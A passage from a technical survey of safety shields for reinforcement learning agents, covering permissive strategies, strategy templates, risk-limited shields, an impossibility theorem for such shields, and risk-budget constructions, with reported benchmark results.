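If the agent must eventually finish its task, there is no longer a unique largest sound set-valued policy. Suppose a drone must eventually land, and every minute it either hovers or lands. It meets the requirement if it hovers for any finite number of minutes and then lands. But a set-valued policy that allows all of these choices has to permit hovering at every minute, so it also allows the drone to hover forever. A sound set-valued policy must therefore end the hovering at some point, and a larger one that allows one more minute would still be sound.

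*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that this limit is general. If a game has a largest winning strategy, the game is essentially a safety game and the strategy amounts to staying in the winning region. The proof works like the drone example. In any other game, some infinite path stays in the winning region forever and still loses. For each finite stretch of that path, some winning strategy follows the path that far and then turns off to win. A strategy that included all these strategies would permit every finite stretch of the losing path, and therefore the whole path.

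They propose a more modest aim, a strategy that allows everything the winning strategies without memory can do. Such a strategy always exists, and they find it by turning the game back into a safety game with counters. A counter records how often the agent has visited undesirable states without making progress in between. A winning strategy without memory can't return to the same undesirable state without making progress, because the environment could then force it to repeat the loop forever. The count under such a strategy therefore never exceeds the number of undesirable states, and the new game can treat any higher count as an error. The new game may be exponentially larger than the original, but they give an algorithm that avoids building all of it.

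A deadline has a similar effect. "The drone lands within 30 minutes" is a safety requirement because any violation can be detected after 30 minutes. It therefore has a largest set of safe actions once the game's states include a clock. However, the designer has to choose the deadline, and a landing at 31 minutes violates the requirement.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a weaker solution: keeping the goal within reach. For example, a shield can block detours that would leave a drone with too little battery to get to its destination. If the learner keeps trying random actions, it will eventually get there. Without an assumption like this, the shield has to force particular actions at some point, and any intervention may come too early, because the agent might have acted in time by itself.

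### Strategy templates

A table of permitted actions can't express "hover as long as you like, but not for ever". Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, replace the table with a template that can. It puts three kinds of conditions on the agent's moves:

- The agent must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
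- If it keeps returning to states where a live group of moves starts, it must make at least one move from that group again and again.

For the drone, marking hovering as co-live is enough to cover every policy that eventually lands it, however long it hovers first.

For a pure safety requirement, the template consists only of unsafe moves and is the same as the largest table. For other goals, Anand and colleagues show that every policy that follows the template wins, but they also give a winning policy with memory that the template excludes. In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than solving the same game with standard methods. Templates for several goals can be combined by imposing all their conditions together. The conditions can conflict, so that the method finds no solution even though one exists, but this did not happen in any of the 1,400 benchmark problems tested.

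Using a template means losing the simple check at each step. An unsafe move can be detected as soon as the agent proposes it, but a drone that must eventually land breaks no condition by hovering, even for a thousand minutes. The shield therefore needs some way to make it land. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses templates in shields for learned policies, which extends shielding to goals such as eventually landing.

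*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games in which both sides move at the same time. In its example, a robot has to enter a green cell alone while a second robot moves around the same small grid. If the first robot's direction is predictable, the second can always block it, so the first has to randomise. A template must then restrict probabilities as well as moves. The probabilities of taking a live move must add up to infinity over all visits. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... satisfy this, so the move is certain to happen eventually. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... add up to only 1, which leaves about a 29% chance that the move never happens. Safety templates remain the largest possible even when policies can randomise, but templates for other goals still leave out some winning policies.

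### Linear time, exponential size

The deletion algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph because it handles each transition only once. When it deletes a state, it goes back along the transitions that lead there and updates the number of safe actions left in each earlier state. Solving a constrained MDP with the same states requires a linear program.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed each shield once, before training. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute on a desktop computer. A shield for a robot on a 9-by-9 grid took 2 seconds. The robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row.

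The difficulty is that the graph grows exponentially with the number of components. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), give the example of two users who share a resource, each of whom is idle, waiting or using it. Two users together have 9 states, fifteen would have about 14 million, and thirty would have about 206 trillion. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states therefore takes time exponential in the number of users.

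A good abstraction helps because it drops every variable that doesn't affect safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The limit is much lower when the agent sees only part of the state, because the shield then has to allow for every state the agent might be in. In that setting, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) finds that traditional methods often fail beyond 10,000 states. The paper splits large problems into smaller ones, such as 16 submodels for a task where the agent has to evade an adversary.

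### One chance in a million

The main weakness of a zero-risk shield is that it blocks every action that can lead to a state outside the winning region, whether the probability is one half or one in a million. A car whose brakes fail once in a million times could never enter a situation where it needed them. In many environments, the winning region doesn't contain the starting state, so no zero-risk shield exists. More computing power would not help, because the deletion algorithm already finds every action that is safe in this sense.

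*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how ruling out all risk can lower reward, using a simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings. In each grid cell, there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone off course. Each shield allowed an action if the lowest achievable probability of a crash within the next 20 steps was no higher than its limit, which was 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With a limit of 0, the drone took a long way round the buildings and ended up with a lower reward. With either of the other limits, it learned to fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. It also learned faster and got a higher reward than both the unshielded drone and the one that could take no risk.

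## Why safe choices stop combining when some risk is allowed

When some risk is allowed, there may be no sound table of actions that contains all the other sound tables. The example from Junges and colleagues shows this. The agent chooses a or b, then c or d, and only a followed by c exceeds the limit of 0.3, with a risk of 0.36.

The following numbers would produce that risk. Action a leads to the second decision with probability 0.6, and action b does so with probability 0.4. Otherwise the run ends safely. At the second decision, action c leads to the bad state with probability 0.6, and action d does so with probability 0.4. The risk is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for a followed by c, 0.24 for a followed by d and for b followed by c, and 0.16 for b followed by d.

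A sound table must block a or c. One such table permits a and b at the first step and only d at the second. Another permits only b at the first step and both c and d at the second. Adding the missing action to either table makes it unsound, so both are maximal, but neither contains the other. There is therefore no largest sound table, and the designer has to decide whether the agent loses a or c.

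### One allowance for all branches

With these numbers, the minimal risk is 0.16, which is 0.14 below the limit of 0.3. Taking a instead of b adds 0.08, and so does taking c instead of d. Either change alone stays within the limit, but both together add 0.20 and exceed it.

A policy's total risk is Σ pᵢrᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the agent enters branch i by chance and rᵢ is the policy's risk in that branch. The limit applies to this total, so whether a risky action is acceptable in one branch depends on how much risk the policy takes in the others. A table can't express this dependence because it restricts the actions in each state separately.

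Safe choices can conflict only if the limit is higher than the minimal risk from the starting state. If the two are equal, as they are when a limit of zero can be met, there is no spare risk to divide among the branches. A policy then meets the limit exactly when it takes a minimal-risk action in every state it can reach, and a table can list those actions.

*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in games that also include chance. Strategy templates still work in these games if the agent must win with probability 1, but they fail if the required probability is lower, because the effect of one decision on the overall probability of winning depends on later choices and chance events. For these lower thresholds, Baier and colleagues compute certificates that cover many winning strategies but not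 all. If the strategy must have the highest possible probability of winning from every state, so that no extra risk is allowed, their method gives a uniquely defined certificate.

### Listing the conflicts

A designer could try to keep every safe policy by storing a list of forbidden combinations of actions instead of a table. In the example, the list would have one entry, "never both a and c". Junges and colleagues call such a combination a conflict set. It is minimal if removing any one action resolves the conflict. They prove that the number of minimal conflict sets can grow exponentially with the number of states.

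The proof uses a row of n states, where n is even, with the bad state at the end. In each state, action a moves the agent forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the run safely, while action b always moves it forward. Each use of a halves the risk of reaching the bad state, so a policy that takes b in k of the states has a risk of (1/2)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The risk limit is (1/2) to the power n/2 + 1, so a policy stays within it exactly when it takes b in fewer than n/2 states.

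Therefore, any n/2 of the b actions form a minimal conflict set. With four states, the limit is 1/8 and any two b actions conflict, which gives six conflict sets. In general, the number of ways to choose n/2 states out of n is at least (√2)ⁿ and usually far larger. It is 184,756 for 20 states and about 138 billion for 40.

The same row has many maximal tables. With 20 states, a sound table can permit b in any nine states if it permits only a in the rest, and there are 167,960 ways to choose the nine. These tables all permit the same number of actions, so counting actions doesn't help a designer choose among them.

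Junges and colleagues note that memory can in theory prevent such conflicts. A shield that counts how often the agent has taken b can permit the first nine uses and block any more, which leaves every safe deterministic policy unchanged. In the 0.36 example, a shield could permit c only if the agent had earlier chosen b. Memory works in both examples because the conflicting actions occur one after the other in the same run.

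### The impossibility theorem

Memory no longer helps when the conflicting actions lie in different branches. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. This holds even for shields that remember the whole run.

For a limit of 0.5, the MDP starts with a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On each side, the agent chooses between a cautious action, which leads to a good state, and a reckless action, which leads to the bad state. A policy that is reckless on only one side has a risk of 0.5, which meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both sides has a risk of 1.

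Suppose a shield meets both requirements, and we apply it to the policy that chooses the reckless action on both sides. When the agent reaches the left side and proposes the reckless action, the shield either changes the action or allows it.

- **The shield changes it.** Consider the policy that is reckless on the left and cautious on the right, which is safe. When this policy arrives on the left, the shield has the same history and the same proposed action as before, so it makes the same change. It has therefore altered a safe policy.
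- **The shield lets it through.** To bring the risk down to 0.5, the shield must then change the reckless action on the right. Consider the policy that is cautious on the left and reckless on the right, which is also safe. When it arrives on the right, the shield again has the same information and makes the same change, so it has altered a safe policy.

Both cases contradict the assumption. The policies differ in what they would have done on the other side. A run never visits both sides, so its record doesn't include that information.

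For other limits, Heck and colleagues adjust the probabilities so the same argument applies. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the first step can lead directly to the bad state with probability 0.05, to each side with probability 0.05, and to the good state with probability 0.85. A policy that is reckless on one side then has a risk of exactly 0.1, and one that is reckless on both sides has a risk of 0.15.

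Suppose a policy can randomise, acting recklessly with probability x on the left and y on the right. The risk is (x + y)/2, so with a limit of 0.5 the safe policies are those with x + y ≤ 1, which form a triangle. A shield can cap x and y, but the cap on one side can't depend on the policy's choice on the other. The policies it leaves unchanged therefore form a rectangle, and no rectangle inside the triangle covers all of it.

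The shield is safe if its two caps add up to at most 1. The caps could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7. None of these three shields is more permissive than another, because each leaves unchanged some policy that the others alter. With a limit of 0, the triangle of safe policies shrinks to the point x = y = 0, and with a limit of 1, the safe policies fill the whole square. In either case, a shield can allow exactly the safe policies, so these two limits cause no conflict.

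The proof assumes that the shield has access only to the choices made in the current run. A designer who has the complete policy in advance can calculate its risk and intervene only if that risk exceeds the limit. This is possible for a trained policy that no longer changes, but not for a learner that is still changing its policy or a person who has never written one down.

The theorem rules out a general method that meets both demands in every MDP, though some MDPs may not contain such a conflict. Heck and colleagues respond with shields that weaken one demand or the other.

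### Scoring what a table blocks

If no table contains all the others, a designer needs another way to compare them. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) scores each table by its largest total of blocked moves along any single run.

Dräger and colleagues look for the sound table with the lowest total penalty for blocked actions. In their robot example, the best table has a penalty of 1. It lets the user choose between two routes, but the average number of moves may rise from 3.5 to 5.

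The designer has to set the penalties, and carelessly chosen ones can favour a useless table. Junges and colleagues found that highly permissive tables often let the agent reach only a few states. The solver can permit every action in an unreachable state, which improves the score without giving the agent any more actions it can use. For example, a table that forbade a drone to take off but permitted every manoeuvre in the air would block only one action, and the drone would never crash. Junges and colleagues suggest counting only reachable states, but their attempts to make the solver do this slowed it down a lot.

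Drawing the permitted set at random can reduce the penalty. In the robot example, a rule that blocks one action only 70% of the time keeps the average at or below 5 moves and has a penalty of 0.7 instead of 1. But if the score adds up penalties over all states, there may be no best random rule. For example, blocking hovering with any fixed probability above zero ensures that the drone eventually lands. A smaller probability always gives a better score, but a probability of zero doesn't ensure landing, so no probability is best. A best fixed table always exists if any table is sound, because there are only finitely many tables.

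### Packing a knapsack

Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best table is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Their proof translates the knapsack problem into this one. The knapsack problem is to choose items with a high enough total value without exceeding a weight limit.

Each item becomes a room, and the agent enters one of the rooms at random, each with equal probability. In each room, one action reaches the goal with a probability equal to the item's value, and the other never reaches it. Blocking the useless action corresponds to packing the item and incurs a penalty equal to the item's weight. The table must guarantee a certain probability of reaching the goal while keeping the total penalty low.

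Suppose there are three rooms, and the useful actions succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Since the agent enters each room with probability 1/3, blocking the useless actions adds 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to the guaranteed chance of success. The penalties for blocking them are 7, 3 and 3. If the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.4, the best table blocks the useless actions in the second and third rooms, for a penalty of 6. If the requirement rises to 0.5, the best table blocks the useless actions in the first room and one of the other two, for a penalty of 10. The best table for a stricter requirement can therefore permit an action that the old table blocked, so a designer can't find the new table just by adding restrictions to the old one.

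Dräger and colleagues study games against an opponent, but their hardness proof uses only MDPs, so the problem is hard even without one. The proof considers only memoryless rules. It covers both fixed and randomly drawn sets, and penalties that either count every state equally or are weighted by how often the agent faces the blocked choice. The proof also needs penalties that differ between actions, because it relies on the knapsack problem, which is easy when all the items weigh the same: packing the most valuable ones first is enough. It therefore doesn't show how hard it is to find the table that permits the most actions, since that counts every action equally.

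For fixed tables, deciding whether some sound table has a penalty below a given threshold is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed table in polynomial time. For randomly drawn sets, Dräger and colleagues prove only that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also show that a better bound would be difficult to prove, because it would improve the known bound for comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. Square roots arise because the best probability for blocking an action can be a square root.

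The linear program for a single constrained policy, by contrast, takes polynomial time to solve. Its solution can contain fractions, which the agent uses as probabilities. A fixed table must either permit or block each action, so finding the best table involves a yes-or-no decision for every action in every state.

### A program with yes-or-no variables

Dräger and colleagues find the best table with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the table permits action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. The variable q(s) is an upper bound on the risk from state s under any compliant policy, and ψ(s, a) is the penalty for blocking a. For a risk limit λ, the program is:

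minimise Σ ψ(s, a)(1 − y(s, a)), subject to

Σₐ y(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state s,

q(s) = 1 for every bad state s,

q(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) q(s′) − (1 − y(s, a)) for every other state s and action a,

q(s₀) ≤ λ for the starting state s₀, and 0 ≤ q(s) ≤ 1.

The condition with P constrains q(s) only for actions the table permits. If the table permits a, then 1 − y(s, a) is zero, and q(s) must be at least the risk that follows from taking a. If the table blocks a, the right-hand side is at most zero and the condition has no effect. In the 0.36 example, permitting both a and c forces q(s₀) to be at least 0.36, which exceeds the limit of 0.3, so the solver must block one of them. If blocking a has a penalty of 2 and blocking c has a penalty of 1, it blocks c.

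This program can't find randomly drawn sets, because multiplying an unknown probability by an unknown risk is not linear. Dräger and colleagues approximate them by allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. In a small model with 49 states, this reduced the penalty from 1.01 for the best fixed table to 0.903 with M = 300. But a larger M makes the program larger and can give a worse answer when time is short. In a sensor-network model with a five-minute limit, the penalty was 0.38 with M = 100 but 1.9 with M = 200, slightly below the fixed table's penalty of 2.

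### Running times

Dräger and colleagues compared the time needed to find one strategy with the time needed to find the best fixed table. The table below gives some of their results with the faster of two commercial solvers. Each model is a game in which an opponent controls part of the environment.

| Case study | States | One strategy | Best table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on virtual machines | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
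| Choosing data sources for a stock-monitoring app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Managing energy use, risk limit 0.1 | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Managing energy use, risk limit 0.01 | 62,245 | 0.04 s | 12.27 s |
| Investing in a futures market | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Forming a team of agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |

In these cases, finding the best table took between 3 and about 300 times as long, but the result sometimes allowed a lot of freedom. The investor had to earn at least 90% of the highest expected profit that any single strategy could guarantee. The best table required the investor to buy shares immediately but left every later choice open. In the energy model, where the risk is that a user departs from the agreed protocol, tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

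The number of states does not reliably predict the running time. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) look for the table that permits the most actions when each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. Their solver took 3.2 seconds for an obstacle course with 113,036 states, while a standard method for finding a single policy took 468 seconds. For a vehicle-navigation model with only 567 states, their solver took 2,565 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single policy.

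The obstacle course was easy because nearly all its states offered only one action. It had 88 more yes-or-no variables than states, while the vehicle model had 1,543 such variables for its 567 states. The vehicle model's running time also rose steeply with size, from 0.6 seconds for 279 states to 46 seconds for 411. But having many choices doesn't always make a model slow. A warehouse model with about 4,000 two-way choices took 0.7 seconds, and its best table blocked almost nothing. The vehicle model shows that the search can be slow even when every action has the same penalty, a case the knapsack proof doesn't cover.

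A designer who can't wait for the best table can stop the solver early. The solvers that Dräger and colleagues use produce a series of tables, each more permissive than the last by the chosen score. Every table is sound, so stopping early gives the agent less choice but doesn't make it less safe.

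## Shields that keep a stated limit on risk

Searching for the best table can be slow, so many shields that allow some risk instead test each action separately against a threshold. This rule is easy to compute, but it doesn't keep the total risk below a stated limit. To do that, a shield has to account for the risk the agent has already taken. It can record the agent's earlier choices, or the designer can add a risk budget to the state.

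### Testing each action separately

Threshold shields measure an action's risk as the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes the action and then acts as safely as possible.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. A higher δ makes the shield stricter, and δ = 1 permits only the safest actions.

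A fixed threshold is easier to interpret, but in some states every action's risk may exceed it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) permits only the safest action in such states. Similarly, Brorholt and colleagues' shield permits an action if the agent can then keep the probability of reaching a bad state within the next h steps at or below a threshold θ. If no action meets this condition, the shield permits every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest.

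These rules apply the threshold at each step without counting the risk already taken. Suppose a drone can either fly close to a wall, with a 2% chance of crashing at each step, or keep clear of it at no risk. A threshold of 2% lets the drone fly close to the wall every time. Over 50 such steps, it crashes with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64, 32 times the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores past risk, and explain that this keeps the computation manageable.

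A stricter threshold can block actions that the limit on total risk would allow. To keep the total risk over 50 steps at 2%, the threshold for each step would have to be about 0.04%. The shield would then block a single action with a risk of 1%, even if the agent took no other risk in the run. The designer would also have to know in advance how many risky steps a run could contain.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for every δ and every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, comparing each action with the safest one can fail even for a single decision. If δ is 0.5, the limit is 0.1, and two actions have risks of 0.1 and 0.14, the shield permits both, although any policy that always takes the riskier one exceeds the limit. If the risks are 0 and 0.1 instead, the shield blocks the riskier action because half of 0.1 is more than 0, even though every policy would have met the limit.

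### Adding up risk along a run

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep a running total of risk. In their example, the agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it chooses between a safe action and a risky action, which leads to the bad state with probability 0.1. At the third point, it faces a risk of 0.1 whatever it does. The minimal risk is therefore 0.1 from every point. The total risk is 0.19 if the agent takes one risky action and 0.271 if it takes two.

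Suppose the limit is 0.2. Each of the two risky actions has a risk of 0.19 when the agent considers it. This is less than twice the minimal risk, so a threshold shield with δ = 0.5 permits both actions, and the agent can exceed the limit by taking both.

The new shields use four quantities. V_min(s) and V_max(s) are the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a bad state that any policy can have from state s. A choice d assigns a probability to each action. Q_min(s, d) is the risk if the agent makes choice d in s and then acts as safely as possible, and Q_max(s, d) is the risk if it then acts as dangerously as possible. From these, Heck and colleagues define two running totals:

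incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) [Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ)],

incurred safety = Σ Pr(hₖ) [V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ)].

The sums cover every step k so far, including the choice the agent is now proposing. The state at step k is sₖ, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability that the agent's choices would lead it to sₖ along the same path. A dangerous choice in an unlikely branch therefore adds little to the incurred risk.

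The optimistic shield permits a choice if the incurred risk is at most λ − V_min(s₀), where λ is the limit and s₀ is the starting state. The pessimistic shield permits a choice if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − λ. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to minimal-risk actions.

Suppose the agent in the example proposes the risky action at the first point with probability 0.5. The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It permits this choice because the choice's Q_min is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, which is only 0.045 above the minimal risk. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. It blocks the choice because the choice's Q_max is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which is only 0.0405 below the highest possible risk.

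If the agent takes the safe action at the first point, the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This exceeds 0.071, so the pessimistic shield allows any action from then on. If the agent instead takes the risky action with certainty, the optimistic shield permits it, because the incurred risk is 0.09. A second risky action would raise the total to 0.171, so the optimistic shield blocks it and avoids the threshold shield's mistake in this example.

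The optimistic shield can still let total risk exceed the limit when risks lie in different branches. In the coin-toss example behind the impossibility theorem, the limit is 0.5 and the agent can be reckless on either side. A reckless choice on one side adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, which equals the limit. The optimistic shield therefore permits recklessness on both sides, for a total risk of 1. The pessimistic shield permits it on neither, because it calculates the risk on each side as if the agent were reckless on the other.

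The theorem shows that two aims are incompatible, and each shield fully achieves one of them. The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but some policies remain unsafe under it. It guarantees only that the choices along any single run could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it changes some safe ones. It changes a policy only if the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy. When λ is 0, both shields permit the same choices as the largest zero-risk shield.

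### Shields that can't permit any more

Some shields between these two extremes stay within the limit and use all of the risk it allows. A shield is safe if it makes every policy safe. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield leaves all the same policies unchanged and at least one more.

In the coin-toss example, a shield that caps the probability of recklessness at 0.3 on one side and 0.5 on the other is safe but not saturated, because the designer could raise the first cap to 0.5. Any two caps that sum to 1 give a saturated shield. A saturated shield permits everything the pessimistic shield permits, and often much more.

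Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. In general, their proof doesn't show how to find one. An MDP with loops has infinitely many possible histories, so the proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that says certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. The proof doesn't need the axiom if the MDP has no loops.

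### Building a shield from observed choices

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield by adding observed choices one at a time. They start with a shield that permits only minimal-risk actions. Each entry in a log of the agent's behaviour consists of a history and the choice that the agent proposed after it. For each entry, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the choice to those the shield permits after that history, along with the earlier choices that led there.
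2. It calculates the risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield permits, working backwards from the longest histories.
3. It keeps the enlarged shield if this risk is at most λ, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

Every shield in the series is safe, because the algorithm checks each addition against the worst permitted policy. The series also moves towards saturation. After any number of entries, some saturated shield makes the same decision about each one.

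Which choices the algorithm keeps depends on the order of the log entries. In the coin-toss example, suppose the log starts with a reckless choice on the left. Adding it raises the worst risk to 0.5, so the algorithm keeps it. Adding a reckless choice on the right would then raise the worst risk to 1, so the algorithm rejects it. If the order were reversed, the algorithm would reject the choice on the left instead. An early entry of little use to the agent can therefore leave too little room under the risk limit for a more valuable choice later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries with another shield.

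The algorithm can also run online, without an existing log. It starts with only minimal-risk actions and adds the agent's proposals after each episode. It therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but can permit it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield during the episode could let it permit a harmless choice at once, but this breaks the guarantee, as the coin toss shows. When the agent arrives on the left and proposes to be reckless, the algorithm adds the choice because the shield doesn't yet permit recklessness on the right. If the coin had sent the agent to the right, the algorithm would have added the reckless choice there for the same reason. A policy that is reckless on both sides would therefore run unchanged, with a risk of 1. Each shield is safe by itself, but the coin determines which one the agent faces. Updating between episodes avoids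 this because the shield is fixed before the coin toss.

### How much the shields permit

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management task in which the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out, and two drone-delivery tasks. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. In each model, a greedy agent pursued reward and ignored safety, a timid agent preferred safe choices, and a third agent acted at random. They tested each combination of model and agent with three risk limits. They built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour.

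The results below are for the greedy agent on the smaller drone model. Without a shield, its risk was 0.240. The threshold shield in the table limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk, rather than their ratio.

| Shield | Choices permitted (limit 0.2) | Risk (limit 0.2) | Choices permitted (limit 0.05) | Risk (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk | 20.7% | 0 | 20.7% | 0 |
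| Pessimistic | 20.7% | 0 | 20.7% | 0 |
| Offline, without memory | 23.9% | 0.054 | 20.8% | 0 |
| Online | 53.8% | 0.160 | 25.4% | 0.049 |
| Offline | 65.6% | 0.200 | 25.9% | 0.050 |
| Threshold | 100% | 0.240 | 21.1% | 0.001 |
| Optimistic | 100% | 0.242 | 81.3% | 0.234 |

With a limit of 0.2, the offline shield used the whole risk allowance and permitted about three times as many choices as the zero-risk shield. The online shield permitted fewer because it had to learn while running. The pessimistic shield was no better than the zero-risk one, and the optimistic shield exceeded both limits. The optimistic shield's risk of 0.242 comes from simulation, so its small difference from the unshielded agent's risk is probably noise.

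The threshold shield was erratic. For the greedy agent in the power-management model, it permitted everything at all three limits, so the risk stayed at 0.479 even when the limit was 0.01. For the greedy agent in the larger drone model with a limit of 0.2, it worked better than the new shields, permitting 91.5% of choices at a risk of 0.139, while the offline shield permitted 74.3%. The designer can only find out how well it works by checking the result for a particular agent. The version that compares risks by ratio was no use in any of the four models, because it permitted only what the zero-risk shield did when the minimal risk was zero, as it was in all four.

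The new shields depend on the agent repeating its paths. For the random agent on the smaller drone model with a limit of 0.2, the offline shield permitted only 72.2% of choices after a million steps, the same as the zero-risk shield. A random agent rarely follows the same path twice, so a choice added for one history seldom applies again. A version without memory permitted 81.2%, probably because information gained about a state applies to every visit there. In other cases, removing the memory made the shield much stricter, as the table shows.

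Agents that behave more regularly can still collect enough data. In most tests, the share of permitted choices was close to its final value after 40,000 steps, though the greedy agent on the smaller drone model took longer.

Speed and memory were acceptable for models of this size. On the smaller drone model, the zero-risk shield handled about 2,700 choices per second, the offline shield 1,600 and the online shield 700, including simulation time. The offline and online shields are slower because they solve a small linear program to check whether a proposed choice is a mixture of permitted ones. The optimistic and pessimistic shields only need to update a running total, and handled 1,800 and 2,300 choices per second. The online shield slows down a lot as episodes get longer, from 2,200 choices per second with episodes of 10 steps to 300 with episodes of 200.

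On this model, the online shield added about 432 megabytes of memory and the offline shield 229, compared with less than 2 for the zero-risk shield. Memory use depends more on the number of recorded choices than on the number of states. On the larger drone model, which has about 47 times as many states, the online shield added only 99 megabytes.

### Putting a risk budget into the state

In a different method, the agent must choose how to divide its risk among the possible next states before one is drawn at random. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each state s with pairs (s, q), where q is a risk budget, the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may have from that point on. A run starts with a budget equal to the risk limit.

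At each step, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action a, as usual. It also chooses a budget b(s′) for each possible next state s′. The shield permits this combined choice if it meets two conditions:

b(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′, and

Σ x(a) P(s, a, s′) b(s′) ≤ q, summed over all actions and next states.

Here β(s′) is the minimal risk from s′, or a slight overestimate of it. The first condition ensures that the agent can keep to its budget wherever it ends up. The second requires the average of the next budgets to be no higher than the current budget. Since β is 1 in a bad state, any immediate chance of a crash counts in full toward that average.

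In the coin-toss example with a limit of 0.5, the budgets for the two sides may add up to 1. The agent can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which lets it be reckless only on the left. It can also assign 0.5 to each and be reckless half the time on either side.

The budget also keeps repeated risks from adding up past the limit. Suppose the drone beside the wall starts with a budget of 0.1, and each step close to the wall carries a 0.02 probability of a crash. After one safe step, the remaining budget is at most (0.1 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.082. After five, it is about 0.004, too little for a sixth, whereas a threshold shield would have permitted all 50 steps. The total risk of five steps is 0.096, and a sixth would raise it to 0.114, above the initial budget.

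The proof that every policy in this larger MDP is safe is by induction on the number of steps. From a safe state, the probability of reaching a bad state within zero steps is zero, which is within any budget. If the budget limits the risk over the next n steps in every state, it also limits the risk over n + 1 steps, because the average of the next budgets is at most the current one. The limit therefore holds over any number of steps.

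This proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so the agent is safe from its first training episode. The list of permitted choices already enforces the constraint, so the learner only has to maximise reward and can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield still allows the best safe policy. If β is exactly the minimal risk, the best policy in the larger MDP earns as much as any safe policy in the original one, including policies that randomise or remember their history. If β is an overestimate, the reward approaches this maximum as β becomes more accurate, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. In the 10-against-4 example, a risk budget of 0.1 lets the agent take the risky action half the time and earn an average of 7, the same as the constrained policy.

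β must not be an underestimate, or the agent might enter a state with a budget that no policy can keep to. The usual way to calculate minimal risks starts from zero and approaches the true values from below, so stopping early gives underestimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method called interval iteration, which calculates upper and lower bounds together, and take the upper one.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

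Local checks now guarantee safety without excluding any safe behaviour. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which is about shields that have only a record of the current run. Such a record doesn't show what the agent would have done on the other side of the coin toss. The budgets supply that information, because the agent has to divide its allowance between the two sides before the toss. No permitted division allows a policy that is reckless on both sides.

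An ordinary policy doesn't include budgets, so it can't run in the larger MDP unchanged. Someone who has the complete policy can translate it by setting each budget to the policy's risk from the next state. If the policy is safe, these budgets always meet both conditions. A learner has no finished policy to translate, so it has to learn how to divide its risk as well as which actions to take. A person who picks one action at a time would also have to decide how much risk to allow in situations that may never occur.

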